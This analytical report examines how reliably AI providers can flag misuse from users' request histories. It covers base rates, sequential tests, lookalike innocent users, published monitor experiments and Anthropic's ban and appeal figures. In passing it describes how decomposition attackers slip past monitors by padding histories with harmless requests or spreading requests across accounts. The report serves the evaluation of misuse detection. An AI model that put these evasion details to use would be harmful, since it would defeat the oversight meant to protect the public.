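Axelsson's conclusion assumes two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, and the article describes its probabilities as subjective. If attacks are much more common than assumed, an alarm is more likely to be right.

A modest error in the base rate would not change much. Gu and colleagues use figures from a large 1998 test of intrusion detectors by DARPA, a US military research agency. The test had 43 attacks in 660,000 events, about three times Axelsson's base rate. One detector, at the setting Gu and colleagues considered best for it, caught 68% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.03%, so only about one alarm in eight would have been correct. The DARPA network was simulated, however, so the organisers chose the attack rate rather than measuring it on a real network.

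Later experience mostly supported Axelsson. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that false alarm rates had improved at most tenfold in about twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. Erbacher estimated that a large network whose detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of its traffic would need nearly 37,000 analysts per shift to check the alarms. This estimate treats every packet (a small unit of network data) as a separate decision, so it overstates the problem for a system that judges whole sessions. But *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a search for malicious commands produced far more false positives in practice than its researchers had expected, and traces this to the base rate.

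Axelsson overstated how common intrusions must be before the calculation changes. He suggests they would have to make up 30% or more of activity, but by his own formula, a detector with 70% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach 50% precision at a base rate of about 1 in 700.

Some real base rates are that high. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious software on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as in the ten-million-account example, the detector produced an average of 2.48 correct alerts and 2.18 false ones a day, a precision of 53%. These figures imply that at least one new package in about 900 was malicious, which is common enough for a good detector to be right more often than not.

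*ADR* (2026) reports results from a monitoring system for AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true and 49% false. The other 17% were correct detections of attack-like behaviour that wasn't malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers. The 34% is much higher than 0.9%, but the most common true alerts involved exposed passwords and other credentials. This happens relatively often and can be accidental, so the 34% is not a success rate for identifying people with bad intentions.

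For an AI provider searching all its accounts, the objection fails at any base rate that the published evidence makes plausible. Even at the high estimate of 1 in 10,000, only 8% of the example detector's flags would be right. The objection is stronger for a provider that searches only dual-use accounts, where the base rate might be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, about 15% of flags would be right for the detector from the split example, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, and about half would be right for a detector with a likelihood ratio of 100 within that group. At the low estimate for dual-use accounts, 1 in 10,000, only 1% of the latter detector's flags would be right.

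Low precision also matters less when there are few cases to check and a false alarm does little harm. *One Detector Fits All* describes a company that accepted a false positive rate of 10% when screening the packages it used. No attacks occurred during the 37-day trial, so all 46 alerts were false, but checking them took an engineer only a few minutes a day. The same precision would be unacceptable if each alert automatically closed a customer's account.

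How often a flag is right also depends on what counts as one case. If two of Axelsson's couple of dozen users had their logins stolen each day, the base rate would be around 1 in 12 per user instead of 1 in 50,000 per record, though each user would also generate thousands of chances for a false alarm. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder using a stolen login might affect far more than ten records. Decomposed misuse might too, so a detector that judges whole accounts could have a much higher likelihood ratio.

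## Does a longer request history make a flag more reliable?

A longer history makes a flag more reliable if each request adds new evidence about what the account holder is doing. Often it doesn't, because one innocent fact, such as the person's job, explains all the suspicious requests. A long history also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake, and it may include requests from several people.

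### How weak clues add up

Suppose a malicious account is twice as likely as an innocent one to send a certain type of request, so the request has a likelihood ratio of 2. If 1 in 100,000 accounts is malicious, one such request raises the probability that an account is malicious to only about 1 in 50,000. But likelihood ratios multiply if the requests are independent, meaning that an innocent user who has sent one suspicious request is no more likely than any other innocent user to send another, and likewise for malicious users. Ten requests then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Seventeen have a ratio of about 131,000, which outweighs the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 and makes the account slightly more likely to be malicious than innocent. After 24 requests, the probability that it is malicious is above 99%.

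The provider should also count harmless-looking requests, which makes reaching even odds take longer. Suppose suspicious requests make up 20% of what malicious accounts send and 10% of what innocent accounts send. A suspicious request still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but a harmless-looking one has a ratio of 80% divided by 90%, or 0.89, which is slight evidence of innocence. A malicious account with this mix would reach even odds after about 260 requests instead of 17, while the typical innocent account would look more and more innocent. Long histories can therefore help clear innocent accounts as well as identify malicious ones, which is probably the best argument for using them.

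Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) turned this reasoning into a formal procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios together as the observations arrive and compares the running product with two limits. The tester concludes that the account is malicious if the product reaches the upper limit or innocent if it falls to the lower one, and keeps observing while it stays between them.

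If the tester accepts a chance α of flagging an innocent account and a chance β of missing a malicious one, the upper limit is about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit about β/(1 − α). The provider with 10 million accounts needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 111,000 for half its flags to be right at 90% recall, so its upper limit would be about 100,000 and its lower limit about 0.1.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one. The test's limit on false positives may matter more to a provider. An innocent user's running total can rise or fall, but its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the account stays open. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets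 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding $1,000.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a modern version that follows a language model's work step by step and raises an alarm when the ratio passes 1/α. The guarantee requires knowing how probable each observation is under both hypotheses. If the tester has to estimate these probabilities from examples, the guarantee holds only with high probability. A provider looking for decomposed misuse would have very few confirmed examples from which to estimate them.

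Wald's test also assumes that an account is either malicious or innocent from the start. If someone sends harmless requests for two years and then begins a harmful project, their running total would be close to zero, and it would take a lot of evidence to raise it. A cumulative-sum rule solves this by not letting the total fall below a floor. *SafeDream* (2026) applies one to conversations. It converts the risk score of each turn to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds the result to a total that can't go below zero. The rule reacts quickly to a change, but the floor limits how much credit a user can build up with harmless requests. The rule also lacks the lifetime guarantee, so an innocent account that stays active long enough will eventually set off an alarm.

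### Every check is another chance to be wrong

A much simpler rule flags an account as soon as a classifier registers a hit on any of its requests. Suppose each innocent request has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a hit. An innocent user then has a 0.999ⁿ chance of sending *n* requests without one. The table shows the share of innocent users that this rule and two alternatives would flag.

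| Requests sent | Any hit | Five or more hits | Hits on at least 0.5% of requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | almost 0% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 97% | almost 0% |

The five-hit rule rarely flags innocent users who send 1,000 requests, but it flags nearly all who send 10,000. Any fixed count becomes more likely to flag innocent users as they send more requests. A rule based on the rate of hits has the opposite problem, because one false hit is enough to flag someone with a short history. The last column also assumes that the provider calculates the rate only once. If it recalculates after every request, anyone with a hit in their first 200 requests will have a rate of at least 0.5% when that hit occurs, so the rule will flag at least 18% of innocent users who send 200 or more requests.

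OpenAI's process for GPT-5 also counts repeated high-risk requests, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* does not say whether the limit rises with a customer's total requests. If the limit does not rise, a large customer would reach it sooner than a small one, even if all the users of both were innocent.

Testing the same record repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem well known in medicine. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, warn that a doctor whose patients die at a normal rate will eventually look odd by chance if someone tests the figures often enough. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways of checking whether an automated judge of AI outputs has changed its standards. A common rolling check raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one source and 67% of those from another, while a sequential test related to Wald's raised them on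 about 3%.

Another remedy is to check less often. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people rate AI answers about scientific literature, looks for anomalous raters by combining the evidence from all of a user's ratings. It tests the total at only five randomly chosen points and allows each test a fifth of the overall false positive rate. Researchers who evaluate detectors can avoid understating the false positive rate by counting a harmless transcript as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does.

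SciArena's correction accounts for repeated checks, but it wouldn't protect an honest rater who gives higher marks than everyone else, because all of that person's ratings would be unusual in the same direction for the same harmless reason.

### One innocent fact can explain every clue

A novelist may ask 40 questions about a poison over a year. If we knew about the novel, the questions would give us almost no further information, because anyone writing it would ask similar ones. If we don't know about it, the first few questions are some evidence of a dangerous interest, but each later one adds less, since a person with any reason to ask the first few would probably ask the others too. Multiplying 40 likelihood ratios as if the questions were independent therefore overstates the evidence.

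This puts a limit on how much a history can prove. Suppose that 1% of innocent users are lookalikes, whose job, course or book leads them to produce histories just like an attacker's. Let *H* be the complete history of an account. Since *H* is as probable from a lookalike as from an attacker,

P(*H* | innocent) ≥ 0.01 × P(*H* | malicious)

The likelihood ratio is P(*H* | malicious) divided by P(*H* | innocent), so it can't exceed 1/0.01, or 100. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 100 gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. The probability of misuse therefore can't rise above about 0.1%, however long the history is.

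Counting accounts gives the same answer. The provider's 10 million accounts include 100 attackers and about 100,000 lookalikes. A detector that correctly ruled out everyone else would still be left with about a thousand lookalikes for every attacker.

The next table shows how wrong the provider could be if it ignored this. An attacker is again twice as likely as an ordinary innocent user to make each suspicious request.

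| Suspicious requests | Probability of misuse if all clues are independent | Probability of misuse if 1% of innocent users are lookalikes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 17 | 57% | 0.10% |
| 30 | 99.99% | 0.10% |

The two calculations nearly agree after five requests. After 30, a provider that assumes the requests are independent is almost certain of misuse, even though the last 20 requests added almost no evidence.

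The 1% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. If only 1 in 10,000 innocent users were lookalikes, the likelihood ratio could reach 10,000 and the probability of misuse about 9%. That probability could reach 50% only if there were no more lookalikes than attackers.

A murder case in England shows how monitoring can flag innocent people whose records resemble a murderer's. Harold Shipman was a family doctor who killed more than 200 patients. Researchers later applied a cumulative-sum test to the death rates of the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that it flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. The test could still have helped, since evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths at an English hospital,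 included an estimate that it would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. But it also flagged about 1.1% of the doctors who were not murderers. Records of where their patients died cleared these doctors. More years of data on death rates probably would not have, because frail residents would have continued to die in the care homes.

Too much agreement among the clues can even be a reason for doubt. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider a police line-up in which the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. They suppose a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that 90% of witnesses will pick the suspect regardless of guilt. The probability of guilt never reaches 95%, even if every witness picks the suspect. Beyond a certain number of witnesses, further agreement lowers the probability, because honest witnesses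 make mistakes, so perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up.

The same thing could happen with accounts. Suppose 90% of a penetration tester's requests look like hacking, but only 50% of an intruder's do, because the intruder mixes in other topics as cover. Each request in an unbroken run of hacking requests then raises the odds that the account belongs to the tester rather than the intruder by a factor of 1.8.

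Lookalikes are never exactly like attackers, and that difference matters. Gunn and colleagues show that if the hidden problem makes a test much less accurate but not completely useless, enough repetitions will eventually give the right answer. Suppose each request is 5% more probable from an attacker than from a lookalike. About 140 independent requests would then raise the probability of misuse from 0.1% to 50%. A very long history might therefore get past the cap, but the provider would have to know what the 5% difference consists of and hope that attackers don't learn to imitate students more closely.

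### When several people share a history

So far, each account has belonged to one person. But a study app might serve 1,000 students through one account, each sending ten innocent requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, each student has a 1% chance of causing at least one hit. Together they send 10,000 requests, and the account has a 97% chance of getting at least five hits.

OpenAI's safety identifiers can prevent this by giving each student a separate history. But they are optional, and they don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so the developer has to send the same identifier each time.

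When several people share an account, their combined requests can also look like a plan. In one family, a nurse might ask about drug overdoses, a teenager about chemistry homework and a grandparent about life insurance. None of these requests is odd, but a reviewer who thinks one person sent them all might well be alarmed. The clues are independent here, since different people sent them, but multiplying their likelihood ratios still gives the wrong answer because the calculation compares one guilty person with one innocent person, when the account has several users.

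Accounts shared by a team or by a reseller's customers cause similar confusion. A research group's account may combine one member's work on a toxin with another's on drug delivery. Banning a reseller's relay like the one Anthropic found would cut off every customer because of what one of them did.

Some attackers spread their requests across accounts, so a provider may want to link accounts that seem related, but this risks false positives on a larger scale. Thirty classmates who do the same security assignment on the same evening will send similar requests at similar times, and a system that looks for coordination could take them for one attacker. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that keeping information across accounts helped less as benign traffic grew. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point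 out that merging unrelated users can make them look harmful, and argue that providers need further evidence, such as reliable identification or proof of authorisation.

### What each scoring rule gets wrong

A provider has to reduce a history to a decision somehow, and each way of doing so puts different people at risk.

| Rule | Innocent users most at risk | Misuse most likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
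| Any hit | Heavy users | Projects in which no single request looks bad |
| Number of hits | Heavy users and shared accounts | Short projects, or ones with few obvious requests |
| Rate of hits | New or light users with one unlucky hit | Attackers who add many harmless requests |
| Recent window | People who work in bursts, such as students before a deadline | Slow projects |
| Most suspicious requests | Heavy users with a few odd requests among thousands | Projects whose parts all look ordinary |
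| Model that reads the whole history | People with unusual interests, and shared accounts | Attackers with a convincing cover story |

An average score is a particularly poor measure of persistence. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks that each unfolded over several turns. In five of them, every user turn matched a suspicious pattern, but the scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, well short of the 0.7 threshold. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are four turns or 400. The proposed replacement starts from the highest score and adds to it if suspicious turns recur and if they belong to several categories. That would catch more of the persistent attackers, but it could also flag penetration testers, whose ordinary work is persistent and covers several categories.

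*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a window of recent requests with a memory that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests. An attacker can push an old request out of the window by sending enough harmless ones, but this doesn't push it out of the memory. However, the memory leaves out the harmless requests that would put the suspicious ones in proportion. If 1% of an innocent person's requests look alarming on their own, 3,000 requests are enough to fill all 30 places. A reviewer would then see 30 alarming requests and none of the other 2,970. Showing the reviewer the total number of requests would help.

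A model that reads the whole history, or summaries of it as in the method of Sumers and colleagues, can detect patterns that a count can't. For example, several ordinary requests may fit together into a dangerous project, or questions about poison may come between drafts of chapters. But a model asked to look for a hidden plan in hundreds of loosely related requests may find one that isn't there. Rereading the history every week also brings back the problem of repeated checks.

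Changing the rule can't remove the cap, because all six rules use the same history. If lookalikes produce the same histories as attackers, any rule will flag both groups equally often.

### What evidence would break the cap?

The provider needs evidence that lookalikes rarely produce. At odds of 1 attacker to 1,000 lookalikes, attackers must be about 1,000 times as likely as lookalikes to produce the evidence just to make the odds even. For example, if half of attackers name a real target, no more than about 1 in 2,000 lookalikes can do so.

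Naming a real target is stronger evidence of misuse when the innocent explanation gives no reason to name one. A crime novelist has little reason to give the model a neighbour's full name and address, so a request that does this is strong evidence. A penetration tester names a real target in every job, so the name means little unless the provider can find out whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

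A plain statement of intent can also be strong evidence, although people write similar things in jokes and fiction. If half of attackers and 1 in 200 lookalikes write something that a reviewer would take for a statement of intent, its likelihood ratio is 100. The probability of misuse would rise from 0.1% to about 9%, which justifies investigating the account but not banning it.

Evidence from outside the conversations can be more useful because the person's job or book doesn't explain it. In one of OpenAI's hacking cases, the account's email address had reportedly sent phishing messages. An attempt to use a stolen password would also be hard to explain as coursework. By contrast, it is only slightly suspicious if someone claims to be writing a novel but their account contains no fiction, since many novelists prefer to write their own prose.

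## How accurate are history-based detectors in experiments?

In most published experiments, detectors that combine a user's requests catch more misuse than detectors that judge each request alone. But they also flag innocent conversations, often 1% to 10% of them, and at those rates false flags outnumber correct ones when misuse is rare. Few of the innocent users in these experiments resemble the people most at risk of a wrongful flag, such as penetration testers, virologists and novelists, so the error rates for those people may well be higher.

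### How much does the history help?

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that remembers up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests. They simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The innocent users' requests came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge whose questions leading models almost never refuse to answer. The harmful requests came from harder questions that such models usually refuse. A language model split the questions in both sets into smaller ones. Each trial drew either an innocent or a harmful user at random, so misuse was far more common than on a real service.

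Brown and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful user higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Compared with scoring prompts separately, the memory raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for a specially trained version of Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model. The larger model was probably better at detecting how the requests fitted together.

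An AUC of 0.86 summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that flag half of all innocent users, but a provider looking for rare misuse can only use the strictest thresholds. If the scores of innocent and harmful users both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC catches about 21% of harmful users when it flags 1% of innocent ones, and only 6% when it flags 0.1%. Precision also fell in the experiment as harmful requests became a smaller share of a harmful user's history, though the memory reduced the drop.

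Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on 582 harmful and 583 innocent transcripts, in which an AI agent carries out a series of requests. They let each monitor flag up to 10% of the innocent transcripts. A monitor given only the agent's latest message flagged 78% of the harmful transcripts, while one given the whole conversation so far flagged 96%.

The requests in these transcripts came from a dataset by Yueh-Han and colleagues. Their *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) proposed having an inexpensive model reassess a conversation with each new request. Pramod and colleagues also tried that paper's prompts, two of which caught about 94% and 95% of harmful transcripts under the same 10% limit.

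Some of this success may have come from flagging too early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. Even the best monitor's first flag fell in that window in only about half of the harmful transcripts, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too soon. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened yet. Such flags count as successes in an ordinary recall figure because the transcript later turns out to be harmful, but an innocent person who took the same steps might also have been flagged.

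A monitor can also combine evidence from several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* compares a standard monitor, which judges each conversation alone, with one that groups similar conversations from different users and asks a language model to review a group once enough suspicion has built up. The researchers mixed conversations from 50 harmful campaigns into benign traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. They counted a benign conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

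| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better in every comparison. A provider that required 85% of campaigns to be caught could use it to halve the number of innocent conversations interrupted. At the stricter setting the gain is smaller, about five more campaigns caught out of 50.

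Keeping more history can also cause errors. In tests of an earlier version, ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false positives. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

### What would these error rates mean on a real service?

The 100-to-1 test would include 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse at least one request in about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if it also did so in every harmful conversation, only 272 of the 672 interrupted conversations would be harmful, a precision of about 40%. The actual precision is probably lower, because the monitor missed a third of the campaigns, and each of the others counted as caught if it stopped just one request.

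At ten benign conversations per harmful one, the same 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with only 2,720 benign ones. The monitor would interrupt 64 to 84 of the benign ones, so its precision would be at most 76% to 81%. It looks about twice as precise in this test even though it wrongly refuses a larger share of benign conversations.

On a service where 1 conversation in 100,000 was harmful, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 1,470 innocent conversations for each harmful one. Its precision would be below 0.1% even if it caught every harmful conversation. A provider could choose a stricter threshold, but then it would miss more campaigns. Results at a false positive rate of around 1% are also a poor guide to how a detector would perform at a rate of one in a million.

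The extrapolation also assumes that the false positive rate stays the same as traffic grows. This is reasonable for a detector that looks at one account at a time, because other people's requests don't affect the score. The rate might rise for a cross-account monitor, because an innocent conversation would have more chances to be grouped with suspicious ones.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower false positive rate. Its detector compares each request with earlier requests from all users, without using account information, and looks for signs that they serve the same harmful aim. It caught just over 76% of harmful projects while flagging less than 0.2% of benign requests. The full dataset had 8,681 harmful projects, about 250,000 innocent tasks split into parts and about 604,000 unrelated benign requests, or roughly 98 innocent tasks and requests for each harmful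 project. The researchers kept a tenth of the data for the final test.

In the same test, a monitor based on the work of Yueh-Han and colleagues had a false positive rate above 10%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the original monitor was meant to follow one person's conversation, not a stream of requests from unrelated people.

The next table applies three of these results to rarer misuse. It treats both rates in each row as if they applied to whole accounts, which makes the detectors look better than they are.

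| Experiment | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pramod and colleagues, whole conversation | 96% of transcripts | 10% of transcripts | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 100-to-1 | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| TwinGate | 76% of projects | 0.2% of requests | 3.7% | 0.4% |

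TwinGate appears to be the most precise by far, but this is partly because its false positive rate is per request. An innocent user who sends 100 requests, each with an independent 0.2% chance of being flagged, has an 18% chance of at least one flag. If the provider flagged every account with at least one flagged request, precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall from 3.7% to about 0.04%. Similarly, at the 1.47% rate, an innocent user with 100 separate conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one refusal.

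Wrongful flags probably cluster among users who do unusual work. If so, fewer innocent users would be flagged than these calculations suggest, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

### Who were the innocent users?

Using these detectors only on accounts with dual-use histories could raise their precision, but the gain depends on how often they wrongly flag specialists. As many as 1 in 100 of these accounts might involve decomposed misuse. At that base rate, the cross-account monitor would have a precision of about 31% if its false positive rate of 1.47% also applied to specialists. That rate comes from benign test data, which may not resemble specialists' work. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of specialists instead, its precision among them would be about 6%.

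In the cross-account experiment, the benign conversations came from collections of AI agents fixing software bugs, working at a command line and navigating websites. The harmful ones came largely from competition-style hacking exercises, which students and professionals use to learn by breaking into systems built for that purpose. The researchers say they aren't claiming that a provider should refuse these exercises, and they warn in their instructions to the reviewing model that the policy may block legitimate defensive work. But a monitor with a perfect score would refuse a student practising for a competition. The experiment therefore shows how well the monitor separates hacking from ordinary programming, which is easier than separating an intruder from a penetration tester.

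TwinGate's benign data exclude many of the difficult cases. Sun, Li and colleagues dropped requests that the original datasets marked as potentially unsafe, then any others that failed a check by Llama Guard. This helps keep harmful requests out of the benign data, but a novelist's question about a lethal dose could easily fail the check too, and the test would then miss any false positive on it. The 0.2% rate is therefore best read as the rate for people who never ask an alarming question.

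The simulated users in Brown and colleagues' experiment are closer to specialists, since their questions come from a test of hazardous knowledge. However, the experiment counts requests as innocent if they derive from questions that leading models answer, and a real virologist may need answers to questions that those models refuse. The simulated histories also consist of requests drawn from a pool, while a real student's requests follow a syllabus and a tester's follow a contract. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the detector could recognize when an innocent project explains why requests belong together.

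Two small experiments did include innocent cases designed to look suspicious. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested three ways of reviewing requests to AI agents in roles such as customer support and code review. All three used the same Claude model but showed it different parts of the record. The test included 26 attack scenarios, 14 ordinary innocent scenarios and 14 innocent scenarios designed to resemble attacks. One kind of look-alike had a long run of routine approvals followed by another request for approval.

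| What the model saw | Attacks flagged | Ordinary innocent scenarios flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole record | 23 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The results support using histories, because both methods that combined sessions cleared every ordinary innocent scenario and flagged fewer look-alikes, though still between a fifth and a half of them. On a harder set of attacks, the model caught 19 of 26 when given the selected messages but only 13 when given the whole record, with the same false positives.

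With only 14 scenarios in each innocent group, these rates are very uncertain. Zero false positives out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and three out of 14 is compatible with a rate from about 5% to 51%. Azarafrooz warns that the scores don't support claims about rates on real traffic. The look-alikes were also artificial, and none was a specialist's account.

The other experiment is about a different problem, detecting scammers in conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary innocent conversations and on 6.6% (5 of 76) of innocent conversations that resembled scams, such as real fraud alerts from banks and messages from genuine recruiters. The 95% confidence interval for the second rate runs from 2.8% to 14.5%, so it is unclear how large the increase is.

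Results were much less encouraging in a test with closely matched innocent requests. In their study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues found that when a service couldn't link accounts, no policy they tested both stopped misuse and kept refusals of those requests within 1%.

Artificial data could also make detectors look worse than they are. A real penetration tester's account may contain client reports, and a novelist's may contain chapters, which could help a reviewer see the innocent explanation. Most of the detectors also used small or inexpensive models, and Brown and colleagues found that the larger of their two models made better use of the history. A provider with a stronger model and complete accounts might therefore do better than the detectors in these experiments. But even a better model couldn't raise the likelihood ratio above its cap when innocent people produce the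 same histories as attackers.

The published false positive rates are probably too low for specialists. Three experiments chose benign data that avoided much of the overlap with misuse, and false alarms were more common in the two experiments that added benign data resembling misuse. Nobody has measured the difference on real specialists' accounts, so there is no sound way to correct the published rates.

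### What would a convincing test need?

A convincing test would use complete histories from real people confirmed to be innocent. An employer could confirm that a penetration tester had permission for each job, and a university could confirm what a student was studying. The histories should cover many months and include some from shared accounts. With the users' consent, a provider could run its detector on these histories without acting on the results.

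The test should count errors per account, so an account wrongly flagged at any time during the period counts as one false positive. The provider should then publish the false positive rate separately for each profession or activity.

The label must also describe the person, not just the conversation. Pramod and colleagues included transcripts in which a user asked for something harmful and the agent refused. They counted a flag as a false positive if the agent refused at the first harmful step. In most cases, the monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. This is a sensible test of whether a monitor responds to what the agent does, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag an innocent user, because the person who asked might still have been malicious.

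Such a test would need thousands of participants. If a detector flagged none of 3,000 innocent penetration testers, the provider could say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate for that group was below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the detector's flags would be correct if 1 in 1,000 of the accounts under review were malicious and it caught 90% of them. If only 1 in 10,000 were malicious, the rate would have to be about 0.01% for the same share of flags to be correct, and showing that would take around 30,000 innocent accounts with no flags.

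A test of a detector that reviews accounts separately doesn't need to reproduce the true base rate. A provider can measure recall on confirmed cases of misuse and the false positive rate on innocent accounts, then calculate precision at any base rate. A cross-account monitor needs to be tested on the volume and mix of traffic it would face in use, because its errors depend on what other people are asking.

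The provider should also fix the threshold before the test begins. Pramod and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same innocent transcripts they reported results on. When they used separate transcripts to choose the thresholds, the share of harmful transcripts with a well-timed first flag fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one model. Results from a threshold fitted to a small group of volunteers could be equally misleading.

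Volunteers would still differ from other users. Someone working on an unpublished vaccine or a confidential security contract might refuse to take part, and people who knew a detector would read their requests might phrase them more carefully. Recruiting through employers would also leave out hobbyists and unpaid novelists. A provider could partly correct for these differences by having reviewers investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts outside the volunteer group, but the reviewers would have to judge many of these users' intentions without outside confirmation.

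## What do AI companies' figures show about wrongful bans?

Company figures suggest that AI providers wrongly ban many people, but they don't show how often a flag for decomposed misuse is wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. Some of those reversals may have been lenient or mistaken, but many of the users were probably innocent. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published error rates for some of the classifiers behind their flags. These rates are mostly for single messages, whereas a ban applies to a whole account.

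### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed on appeal. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
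| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. The overturn rate, the share of appealed bans that the provider reverses, more than tripled.

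The share of appealed bans that were reversed may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or because the mix of bans changed. Suppose reviewers always reverse 2% of appealed bans for misuse and 12% of appealed bans for breaking the rules on supported countries, because a traveller can prove where they live. If the second kind grew from 13% to 86% of appeals, the overall reversal rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6% with no change in the accuracy of either kind of ban. A single faulty batch of about 30,000 bans would cause the same rise if every user in it appealed and won.

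Anthropic's older figures may not be comparable with its newer ones. When it published its numbers for late 2024, and again in August 2025, it described bans only as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have changed what it counted, or only how it described the count.

The columns don't necessarily follow the same accounts either. Someone banned in December may appeal in January and win in July. One person may appeal several times, and one appeal may cover many accounts. A single appeal may have covered the more than 60 accounts that Anthropic restored at the fintech company Belo, a case described in Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*.

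### Why neither percentage is the error rate

Neither 0.37%, the share of bans overturned on appeal, nor 10.6%, the share of appeals that succeeded, establishes how many bans were wrong. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026) treats the roughly nine in ten appeals that failed as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender, but an appeal may have failed because the ban was correct.

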